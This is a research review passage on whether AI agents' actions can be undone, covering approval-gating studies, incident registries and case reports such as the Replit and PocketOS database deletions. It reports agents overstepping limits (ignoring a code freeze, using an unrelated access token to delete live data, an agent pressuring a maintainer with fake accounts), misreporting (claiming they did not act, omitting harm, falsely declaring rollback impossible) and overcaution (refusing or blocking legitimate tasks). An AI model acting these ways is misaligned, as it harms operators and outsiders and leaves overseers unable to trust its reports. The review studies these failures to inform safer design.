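Independent raters would be better evidence, and a study of permissions suggests they can agree on simpler questions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), three people labelled 120 tools from their names, descriptions and inputs. They agreed closely on whether a tool deletes, sends or spends (0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Those categories describe what a tool does, but whether an operator can reverse the result depends on backups, permissions and other people, which don't appear in a tool's description.

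Author-drafted labels are still useful because anyone can test them one at a time. Waghmare and Sufi had placed Git's commit tool in R1, but their own test showed that undoing a commit made halfway through a merge loses Git's record of the merge. The label is therefore correct only under a condition they left out of the draft. Estimating an error rate for the whole list would require raters who haven't seen the draft and trial runs of the undo for a random sample of tools.

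### Searching for a way back before acting

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) searches for a way to reverse an action each time the agent proposes a change, instead of storing one class per tool. A person first writes down, for each tool, which other tool reverses it, under what conditions and with what loss. When the agent proposes one or more calls, POLAR works backwards from the last to the first, looking for a call that would reverse each one and checking any conditions against the current data.

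Each reversing step $u$ gets a score $\varphi(u)$ between 0 and 1. An exact reversal scores $w$, the author's confidence in the entry. A reversal that works only within certain limits also scores $w$ if the limits hold, and otherwise 0. A compensation that loses a share $l$ of the value scores $w(1-l)$. If the action uses something up for good or has an effect on outsiders, the score is 0. The whole sequence $\pi$ is only as good as its weakest step:

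$$\varphi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \varphi(u)$$

POLAR blocks an action if it finds no complete sequence of reversing calls or if the score is below 0.80. With a confidence of 0.95, a cancellation that loses 10 percent scores 0.855 and passes, while one that loses 20 percent scores 0.76 and is blocked. POLAR never runs the reversing calls, so a pass means only that the action is reversible in theory.

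Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on a later version of tau-bench, with six models in three simulated businesses and 150 runs for each combination. Average scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, the four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points (out of 1) and the two stronger ones lost points. On retail tasks, the open model gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. For that model, POLAR most often blocked the tool that returns a delivered order (150 times), although returning an order is a legitimate customer request.

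Even the airline gain may have little to do with the search. In a separate test, Kang and colleagues allowed only exact reversals. The airline tools have no exact reversals, so POLAR blocked nearly every change, but the score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. A weak agent apparently does better on these tasks when it changes less. The scores also measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm, so we can't tell from them how many of the blocked actions were mistakes.

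The retail result points to a general problem with blocking. A support agent's job consists largely of actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending replies and accepting returns. Knowing that an action is final is a reason to check it, but POLAR's strict setting blocks it. Kang and colleagues also built a version that asks the user, but their surviving records don't support a comparison.

### Whether models pause on their own

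*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether capable models recognise irreversible actions on their own and ask first, using 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task but refuse or ask about the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a missing recipient, a contradiction or a disproportionate risk. A model scores only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

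The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of the pairs right, and the average was 45.7 percent. In the category for high-stakes actions, scores ran from 6.7 to 53.3 percent. Models were no more careful when a task would change something, holding back correctly in 58.5 percent of those cases and 61.8 percent of the cases that only asked for information. Each model tried each task only once, and newer models may do better, since all 17 date from May 2026 or earlier.

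In one case, Gemini 3 Flash was instructed to make an archive copy of a file and then permanently delete everything in the documents folder. It did so without asking, and deleted the archive it had just made. The model followed the instruction, and Liu and colleagues accept that their idea of when an agent should stop is a convention. But the two parts of the request conflicted, and a single question would have settled what to do with the archive.

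Three other models tried to send $5 million from a personal account, and the transfers failed only because the account held $4,825.33. Seven models cancelled a flight before they noticed that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6 percent of the runs where an agent should have held back, it acted and then reported that it hadn't, so an operator who read only the final message would not know there was anything to undo.

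Telling models to be careful helps some and hurts others. With a strong warning in its instructions, Gemini 3 Flash held back correctly in 75 percent of cases, up from 44, and its score on pairs rose from 40 to 63 percent. Claude Opus 4.7 was already cautious, and the same warning made it refuse so many legitimate tasks that its score fell from 59 to 51.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, conclude that the model shouldn't decide which actions need approval. In their design, the operator's policy specifies which tools need explicit approval, and software enforces the pause. Across 144 scenarios, this blocked 87.5 to 91 percent of hazardous actions and remained usable in 75 to 92 percent of the authorised ones. The policy is only as good as its list of tools, and Waghmare and Sufi had difficulty drawing up such a list.

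### Fixed labels with a model for the doubtful cases

Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, combines the two approaches (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). The developer labels each action as always, never or possibly irreversible. Actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, need the user's approval first, while those that never are, such as scrolling, run at once. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible because it can open a menu or place an order. For actions in this group, a language model assesses each proposed action to determine whether the user needs to approve it.

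This way, the model judges only the cases where a fixed label can't work, and it answers a narrower question than the agents in the AgentAbstain tests did. It can still answer wrongly, and then nobody sees the action before it happens.

Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use the system for an hour each. Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, while several wanted approvals for payments. Two preferred more approval requests than strictly necessary. The study recorded participants' opinions and didn't test whether participants would have caught a wrong action.

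### Whether people read what they approve

If people are asked to approve every irreversible action, they may get so many requests that they stop reading them. To estimate the number of requests, Waghmare and Sufi counted the calls at which their software would have asked for approval in 2,158 recorded runs of an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, the software would have asked 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run.

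A much simpler rule, asking before anything that writes, produced 1,895 requests, so the classes saved none. The classes did help in the runs where an attacker had planted instructions. Of the 29 attacks that Waghmare and Sufi could trace to a particular action, their software would have asked about all 29 and the simple rule about 18. All 11 extra cases came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. When they counted such visits as ordinary reading, their software would have asked about only 18.

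At this rate, if 2 percent of runs contained a wrong action, a reviewer would see about 80 requests for each one worth refusing. Several sources suggest that people then approve requests without checking them. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) interviewed 16 users of AI agents. Three read the requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to stop them appearing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the action had been approved automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative, for example because it showed a command without its effect on the files. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and growing less careful over time.

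The best controlled evidence is less clear. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action individually. Another first set standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but its blocking rate for the seven excessive actions was 20 percentage points lower. If only the number of requests mattered, this group should have blocked more of them.

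The rules did little because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through in this group, a person had approved 133. A single sitting of 18 actions is too short to observe habits that take weeks to form, and the groups differed in more than the number of requests. Still, the study shows that people approve unwanted actions even when they see few requests, so reducing the number of requests won't be enough.

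An agent can make fewer requests for permission if it works freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area where it can't affect anything else. Anthropic reports that this reduced Claude Code's requests by 84 percent, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Sandboxing suits coding, where most of the work stays on one machine, but a support agent's emails and refunds have to take effect outside the sandbox.

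Improving approval requests may help more than reducing their number. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests should show whether the user could recover from the action. Reversibility classes could be useful here even with imperfect labels. A reviewer can judge "Charge 40 euros; refundable for a fee of 1 euro" more easily than the command alone.

Even good approval requests would have overwhelmed the shop's staff. They would have had to make a decision every five seconds to approve all 466 actions in 40 minutes, or every eight seconds to approve only the 300 emails. If the software had grouped the emails in batches of 20, staff would have received a request every two minutes and 40 seconds. A reviewer would also have seen 20 similar emails side by side, making a repeated mistake easier to notice.

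## What incident registries and usage data show

How much checking an operator should do depends on how often agents do lasting damage outside the operator's systems. Nobody has measured this directly. Researchers have collected incident reports, which show what kinds of damage occur but not how often. They have also sampled ordinary use, which gives a rough idea of how often agents take irreversible actions but not how many of those were mistakes.

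### The ROGUE-AI catalogue

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a project that used AI agents to search the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. The search found 253. Other agents compared each one with the most detailed source they could open, such as the company's own account. They corrected 76 records, found 2 that the sources contradicted, and could not confirm 7. In one of the contradicted cases, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a season of a television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

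Wang and colleagues kept 199 of the 244 verified incidents. In each of these, an action chosen by the agent caused the harm, and the researchers could try to reproduce the incident without training a model. Coding agents account for 67 of the 199, agents that handle payments or trading for 10, and customer-facing agents like the shop's for 5.

Only 72 of the 199 cases caused harm in real use. Of the rest, 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on commercial products, 28 came from AI companies' own evaluations, and 10 came from reports on attack campaigns. Data loss was the most common harm among the 72, with 32 cases. Sixty-two of the 72 involved no attacker. Most often the agent acted on the wrong target, such as the live database instead of a test copy, or took a drastic step that nobody had to confirm.

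Incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, from about one a month to nearly eight. Incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. The rise in incidents without an attacker doesn't show that agents became more careless, because people were also using them much more. According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects that coding agents work on has more than doubled since late 2025. Journalists and users may also have become quicker to report an agent's mistakes.

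Wang and colleagues also rebuilt 96 of the incidents as offline tests. Nearly every test had a matching control that lacked only the hazard blamed for the original incident. Five current models repeated the mistake in 18 to 33 percent of runs with the hazard and in at most 1 percent without it. The higher rates apply only to tasks that contain a known hazard. Nobody has counted how many ordinary tasks contain one, but if one in 1,000 did, an agent that made the mistake a quarter of the time would do damage once in 4,000 tasks.

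### Demonstrated and realised harm

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records covering 2022 to early September 2026, which remained after duplicates were merged among 602 candidate reports. It separates realised harm, which a real person or company suffered, from demonstrated harm, which someone only showed to be possible. For example, the harm is demonstrated if a researcher tricks a mail assistant into leaking a test file, and realised if the assistant leaks a customer's file to a thief.

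| How the event became public | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt observed in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness that its finder disclosed | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| All | 487 | 184 |

Realised harm makes up 38 percent of the whole registry, and 24 percent (81 of 336) of the records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Neither figure measures risk, because both depend on which sources the records come from. A researcher who publishes many demonstrations lowers the share of realised harm without making any agent safer. When Kumar and colleagues removed records from the largest single source, an independent research website, the 24 percent share rose to 31 percent. It rose to 40 percent when they removed the ten largest sources.

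The registry also counts each event once, no matter how many people it affected. The shop's 466 side effects would count as one record, the same as a single wrong email.

Incident catalogues differ greatly in what they include. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 incidents in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, all cases in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. The shop's faulty agent wouldn't count, because it was trying to do its job. The totals of 44, 199 and 487 therefore don't estimate the same quantity.

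### Failures that users reported on GitHub

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) studied only coding assistants. They collected 16,586 GitHub issues (problem reports posted by users) from 13 projects. Three language models narrowed these to 789, and human reviewers confirmed 547 as safety failures.

In 134 of the 547 cases (24.5 percent), the agent destroyed data, code or system files without permission. The reviewers gave 150 cases (27.4 percent) the highest severity score, defined as "immediate, irreversible harm". Data loss occurred in 170 cases. These groups overlap, so their counts can't be added together.

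Some of the failures rated irreversible might be reversible. One example of the highest score is the deletion of about 3,000 lines of working code, which a developer could restore from a Git commit or a backup if one existed. Another is 2,400 dollars spent on unneeded cloud services, which the provider might agree to refund. The reviewers had only the users' posts, and users who later recovered their files had little reason to update their posts. The 27.4 percent is best read as the share of reported failures that looked beyond repair to the people describing them.

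Most sessions never lead to an issue, so 547 out of 16,586 is not a failure rate. Al Hasan and Biswas warn that issue trackers overrepresent severe, visible failures and can't be used to estimate how likely a task is to go wrong.

### How many ordinary actions are irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on ordinary use instead of complaints. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API in late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude classified each call using the instructions and conversation that led up to it. Only 0.8 percent of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

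The figure covers only one company's models, and privacy rules kept staff from checking the labels against the underlying data. Anthropic also can't tell whether a call took effect in the real world or was part of a test. A label based on a single call may miss facts that determine whether an action can be undone, such as whether a storage service keeps deleted files.

The average also combines very different agents. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample, and a coding agent may read and edit dozens of files before it does anything that others can see. If a support agent makes five lookups and sends one email per customer, about 17 percent of its calls are irreversible, some 20 times the average.

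Even 0.8 percent adds up quickly. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, cite a collection of 6,000 coding sessions with more than 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 per session. If Anthropic's share held for such sessions, a company running 1,000 of them a day would see

$$1{,}000 \times 59 \times 0.008 \approx 470$$

irreversible actions a day. Nearly all of them would be intended. If one in 100 were a mistake, which is an invented figure, the company would make almost 5 irreversible mistakes a day and about 1,700 a year. ROGUE-AI found 72 incidents with real harm in the whole world over 22 months. Either agents' irreversible actions are wrong far less often than one time in 100, or the catalogues miss nearly all of the mistakes. The available data can't settle which, and both may be true.

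### What developers complained about in 20,574 sessions

Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 coding sessions that developers had made public, in a newer dataset that runs to April 2026. A language model searched the logs for moments when the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, and found 16,118 of them.

In 90.5 percent of these episodes, the only cost was the developer's effort and trust. The agent did damage that was easy to reverse in 1,361 episodes and damage that was hard to reverse in 11, or about one session in 1,900. Their percentages for where the damage occurred work out to these counts:

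| Where the damage was | Easy to reverse | Hard to reverse | Share hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code or the current task | 1,039 | 1 | 0.1% |
| The wider project, such as its Git history or live website | 250 | 4 | 1.6% |
| The computer's setup | 28 | 1 | 3% |
| Outside systems | 44 | 5 | 10% |

Damage to outside systems was about 100 times as likely to be hard to reverse as damage to the code. One would expect this if recovery depends on who controls the changed state, and few other figures on real use show the same pattern.

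However, the 10 percent is based on five cases, so the true value could be anywhere from about 4 to 22 percent because of sampling error alone. The labels are also rough. When Tang and colleagues checked 100 episodes by hand, the model's severity rating matched the experts' in only 64 percent. With more than 16,000 episodes, a small rate of mislabelling could easily change a count as low as 11.

The study also covers only mistakes that the developer noticed and mentioned during the session. It misses problems that developers fixed without comment or discovered later, such as an email sent to the wrong person. Coding is a favourable setting because the developer is often watching. Agents run from the command line tend to work more independently than those inside a code editor, and a larger share of their damage was to outside systems (7.8 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for agents in an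 editor).

### Mistakes that never reach a catalogue

When an agent deletes a database, the operator usually notices soon, knows which agent did it, and has a story that others will want to read. Someone who receives a wrong email may not know that an agent wrote it. A customer who is 40 euros short complains to the shop or the bank, where staff treat the shortfall as an ordinary billing error.

Suppose agents cause 100 serious deletions and 10,000 small mispayments in a year. If people publicly report one deletion in five and one mispayment in 2,000, a catalogue will contain 20 deletions and 5 mispayments. Deletions will look four times as common as mispayments, when they were actually a hundredth as common.

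Agents' own reports often leave out the harm they caused. In the ROGUE-AI tests, the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents in Li's simulated services duplicated an action, they tended to report the task as completed, and in 80 percent of runs they listed no action as uncertain. An operator who relies on such messages won't know there is anything to report.

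The bias probably also makes the damage look easier to undo than it is. Catalogues full of deletions mostly cover damage that better backups would prevent, and they give the least space to damage that is immediately permanent, such as a wrong email.

A true rate would also require a count of all the actions agents take, and no single party has one. Anthropic sees the tool calls its models request but can't reliably link separate API requests into one session, and it often can't see what the customer's software did with them. A payment company sees the charges and refunds but may not be able to tell which ones an agent made.

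### Whether anyone records recovery

None of these sources includes the most useful data for this subject, which would be the share of mistaken external actions that operators later undid and what effects remained afterwards.

ROGUE-AI labels each incident by setting, root cause, attacker, type of harm, whether reproducing it requires training a model, and whether the agent's decision caused it. None of these labels covers recovery. The Agent Incident Registry has a field for reversibility, but Kumar and colleagues left it out of their analysis, along with financial loss, because so few public reports contain the information. Al Hasan and Biswas combine the damage and the effort of repairing it in one severity score. Tang and colleagues come closest to measuring recovery, but their labels describe how hard a repair looked from the conversation. In about 91 percent of their episodes, the log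 doesn't show whether anyone solved the problem.

An operator could collect the missing figures for its own agent by recording, for each mistake, when the agent acted, when someone noticed, what staff tried, what they recovered and what it cost. The shop already has most of this, because the payment company reports whether each refund succeeded. If 118 of the 120 refunds succeeded and 2 failed because the customers had closed their accounts, the shop would have recovered 98 percent of the wrong charges, less the fees, and none of the 300 emails.

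## Incidents in which agents deleted data or acted on outsiders

The registries leave out recovery, so the best public evidence about it comes from individual cases. The people affected usually report what they lost and what they got back, and sometimes the provider publishes its own account.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit hosts software and offers an AI agent that writes it from plain-language instructions. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, had spent nine days building an app with the agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, and by SaaStr's count it received eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent kept making changes, and when some database queries came back empty, it ran commands that erased 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The data were live because Replit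 used one database for both testing and real use, which SaaStr hadn't realised.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work because it had destroyed every version of the database. Analytics India Magazine accordingly reported that the deletion couldn't be reversed. But Lemkin recovered the data by hand, according to Fortune (2025). The Stack quoted Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that the company had backups and a one-click restore for entire projects. SaaStr confirms that the recovery succeeded but doesn't say how long the data were missing, and it mentions no records that stayed lost. Kumar and colleagues cite the incident as an example of real data loss without noting the recovery.

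The agent's answer about recovery was wrong partly because it had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. SaaStr writes that this answer nearly prevented the recovery. After a deletion, an operator should therefore ask the provider what can be recovered rather than rely on the agent.

Within days, Replit began giving each app separate databases for development and live use, and restricted the agent to the development database by default. It also gave the agent access to the documentation and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr points out that none of this enforces a code freeze. Restoring a backup is also risky. According to Replit's current instructions, a restore switches the live database to the older data, and a customer who picks the wrong backup needs Replit's support staff to get the newer data back.

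### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. The agent ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* by PocketOS's founder, Crane.

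The agent found a Railway access token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains. The agent made one deletion request, which affected the backups as well. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, reports instead that the agent found a key for Amazon's cloud, deleted the database and then went looking for the backups. That version is almost certainly wrong, because Crane and Railway's Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, print the same request, which went to Railway's API and named the same volume.

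Crane at first believed that the backups were gone, because Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. PocketOS restored its newest other copy, which was three months old, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Abdelwahab later explained that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, including those who haven't set up backups. Railway recovered the database, though Abdelwahab doesn't say from which copy. Tom's Hardware described the data as restored "apparently in full".

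The recovery took two to three days. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports a 30-hour outage and a recovery two days after the deletion. The 30-hour figure appears to come from Crane's post, where it is how long Railway had gone without answering, not the length of the outage.

Recovering the data did not undo the weekend's disruption. On Saturday morning, people came to collect rental cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. The older backup also lacked customers who had joined PocketOS in the previous three months, though the payment company Stripe was still billing them. The shop would face the same mismatch if it restored its own database. PocketOS's full recovery should have resolved most of the mismatch, but any bookings that customers had entered in the older copy over the weekend would still have needed merging.

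Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane complains that every Railway token has full power over the account. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace or one project, but accepts that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens would have limited which projects the agent could reach, but Abdelwahab mentions no limit on the kinds of operation they allowed. A token limited to changing web domains would have prevented the deletion.

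### The same request, eleven days earlier

The outcome at PocketOS depended on more than whether a copy existed. On 13 April, another Railway customer was trying to fix a database that had two volumes attached, and deleted the wrong one through the same API request (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). The customer asked whether Railway had a copy of its own. A Railway employee answered that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the web dashboard. Railway's system later marked the discussion as solved because nobody had replied.

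If Railway keeps disaster backups for every customer, it may have had a copy of this database too. The two cases may have differed in ways that neither account mentions, such as how quickly Railway's engineers looked at the disk. Crane had written publicly to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which may well have helped. Either way, a copy that only the provider can reach is useful only if the provider is willing to retrieve it, and Railway's published terms at the time did not promise this for API deletions.

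Volumes deleted through Railway's API have since become recoverable for 48 hours, as in the dashboard, according to the company's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), dated 1 May. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting the backups. These changes would have spared both customers, who noticed the loss quickly. They help less when nobody is watching. If an agent deletes a volume at 17:00 on a Friday, the window closes at 17:00 on Sunday, before most offices reopen.

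### A live database used as scratch space, July 2026

The developer ran a personal website that compares software tools and asked Claude Opus 5 to rework the comparison pages. According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the developer's Reddit post, the developer connected the agent directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and fix problems without asking.

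The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing the structure of databases. One Prisma command compares two versions of a structure using a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave it the address of the live database. Prisma emptied all 22 tables, including users, reviews, ratings and nearly 130 entries about tools, then started to rebuild them from outdated instructions. Two tables disappeared entirely because they weren't in those instructions. The process took about ten minutes. The agent then told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was at fault.

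The `migrate diff` command can destroy data, depending on which address the agent passes to it, although its name suggests that it only reads.

Antipov reports that most of the data was recoverable, some of it from places other than the developer's backups. Because the backups were incomplete, the developer had to rebuild the site and refill the database. Antipov gives no figure for how long this took or how much was lost for good. It was a hobby project, which limited the damage.

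Prisma responded by removing the dangerous operations. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), published on the same day as Antipov's report, announces that version 8 has no reset command and no shadow database. This protects even developers who give an agent too much access, but only from data loss through those operations. An agent with full access can still delete a table with an ordinary database command.

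### 48,218 files in 103 seconds, September 2026

According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a developer using Claude Code to repair software that analyses historical stock-option prices told the agent to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", the set of copies used for testing.

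The existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new one that deleted the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. The new script followed them and deleted what it found there. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) reports from the script's log that it deleted 55,550 files, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The developer believes the other 48,218 belonged to the live project.

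The script went through about 540 files a second, too fast for anyone to step in. The agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, but by then the script had finished.

The project used Git, which stores version history in a folder inside the project, and the script damaged that folder too. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer had no up-to-date copy on another machine. Claude Code's checkpoints wouldn't have helped either, because a script deleted the files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable, and none of the reports mentions any recovered files.

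All of these reports go back to one Reddit post, which has since been deleted, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Antipov adds that no one has independently confirmed the scale. The mechanism is believable, though, because scripts that follow links while deleting have long caused accidents, with or without AI. Antipov also mentions that Claude Code has a sandbox that limits which files its commands can touch, but it works on Windows only if the user has installed WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux.

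### The Swedish television season, October 2026

On 14 October 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarised a report in the newspaper *Aftonbladet* about *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality series due to start within weeks. According to the newspaper's sources, the production company had given an AI agent access to the server that held the finished edit, and the agent deleted the whole project, destroying many hundreds of days of work.

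The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown but knew nothing about an agent. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an AI agent had acted on its own and attributed the loss to human error. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, observed that this wording didn't quite rule out AI. Five days later, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement.

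TV4 has a clear interest in how the story is told, but an anonymous source at a production company might too, and the investigation is the only account attributed to a named person. The case probably shouldn't be counted as an agent's mistake.

The recovery is still instructive, whoever deleted the edit. The backup failed and the edit was lost, but the raw footage survived, so the producers can cut the season again. TV4 moved the launch from 22 November into 2027.

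### Two cases with thinner records

In late February 2026, Alexey Grigorev used Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud, where it would share infrastructure with another of Grigorev's sites. Claude advised against sharing, but Grigorev went ahead. The agent then deleted two and a half years of records and the snapshots meant for recovering them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*. Grigorev says Amazon's support staff found another snapshot that wasn't visible to the customer and restored the database about a day later.

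In another case, which ended worse, an agent ran a deletion script in the background for four minutes on a computer with a solid-state drive, according to the security blog The CyberSec Guru. The agent noticed the problem and tried to stop the script. Recovery programs could later read the names of the deleted files, but the contents were all zeros. Solid-state drives clear deleted space soon after the operating system reports it as free, so file recovery often fails on them and a second copy is more important than it used to be.

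### People at the other end

In all the cases above, the main loss was the operator's own data. When an agent has dealt with someone other than the operator, restoring a backup does not undo the effects on that person.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity test on an Anthropic model with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. The agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found that no harm resulted (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). Most of the technical effects are reversible, since a project can reject code and a website can close fake accounts. But the maintainer can't recover the time spent dealing with those accounts, and may reasonably trust the next unknown contributor less.

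In April 2025, Cursor's own customer support gave a user false information. Some users had found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One asked support about it and received an email, signed "Sam", saying that a subscription covered only one device. Cursor had no such policy. "Sam" was an AI support bot that had made it up. The user posted the answer on Reddit, and others announced that they were cancelling. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, then published a correction and an apology, and the company refunded the user and began labelling AI-written support emails. Cursor could offer the other readers only a correction, and it had no way to know who had read the false answer but missed the correction. The shop would be in the same position with its 300 emails.

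In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at *The Washington Post*, asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to look for cheap eggs. Operator instead bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery, with the card saved in Fowler's grocery account. OpenAI had designed it to ask before buying anything, and acknowledged that Operator had failed to do so. The grocery service had received a valid order from a logged-in customer, so any refund depended on its rules and goodwill.

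Disclosure inside a company can be just as irreversible. Smith quotes the head of AppViewX, a security vendor, on an agent told to create a sample database for testing. The agent found a login key for another server, copied real customer data from it, and put the data, including personal details, where the whole team could see them. Deleting the test database would remove the copy, but colleagues would still know what they had read. This account deserves less weight than the other cases because the company is unnamed and AppViewX sells a product to prevent such accidents. Smith also mentions public reports of a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part directly. Even if the victim of a breach restores its files, it still has to work out what the intruder saw and replace any exposed credentials.

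### Which deletions came back

The obvious hypothesis is that a deletion is recoverable if a copy lies outside the agent's reach. The cases mostly support it.

| Case | Surviving copy | What came back | Time | What didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Replit's backups | The records | Not stated | Nothing reported |
| PocketOS | Copies on Railway's side | Apparently all data | 2–3 days | A weekend of rentals without records |
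| Grigorev | A snapshot that only Amazon could see | The database | About a day | Nothing reported |
| Opus 5 | Incomplete backups and other sources | Most of the data | Not stated | Some content; the site needed rebuilding |
| 48,218 files | No current copy | Nothing reported | – | The files and their Git history |
| Solid-state drive | None reported | File names only | – | The contents |
| TV season (human error, according to TV4) | Raw footage; the backup had failed | The footage | Months | The finished edit |
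| Railway customer, 13 April | Possibly a copy at Railway | Nothing, according to Railway's staff | – | The database |

An agent with access to a backup can destroy it, however far away it is stored. Railway's ordinary backups were on the company's servers, yet one request with the right token made them disappear from the customer's view. The Git history was on the same disk as the files, so it was deleted with them. In both cases, the agent could destroy the backup or history with the same permission it needed for its work. By contrast, it had no credential for whatever copy Railway's engineers used to restore the data.

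The exceptions depended on how good the copy was and whether its holder was willing to restore it. The television producers had a backup that didn't work. The developer in the Opus 5 case had one that covered only part of the site, and Crane's own spare copy was three months out of date. The customer of 13 April may have had a good copy at Railway and still got nothing. An operator can check most of this beforehand by restoring a backup to a spare machine now and then and by asking the provider in writing what it will recover, for whom, and how fast.

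In May 2026, a Railway customer believed that Railway's own agent had erased a live database while investigating a crash, but nothing was lost (danniel-porto, 2026, *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*). Railway's automated reply noted that the customer's screenshots showed the deletion as "Discarded". Railway's agent only stages such changes, and they take effect when the user deploys them. This commercial product uses the same idea as a held action in Atomix or Cordon. The customer was still frightened, because the agent had written as though the deletion had already happened.

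### Limits of a few famous cases

The data was fully recovered in three of the six deletions by agents in the table, but these cases are not a reliable guide to how often recovery succeeds. Easy recoveries are probably missing, because a developer who restores a database from last night's backup in ten minutes has little reason to write about it. Total losses that went largely unnoticed because the people affected had few followers are probably missing too. The cases don't show which kind is missing more often.

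We also can't conclude from these cases that agents are worse than people. On 13 April, a customer reported making the same request that Cursor's agent made eleven days later, and TV4 blames a human for its lost season. A fair comparison would require the number of deletions that people and agents each carry out on live systems, and no source in this area gives both.

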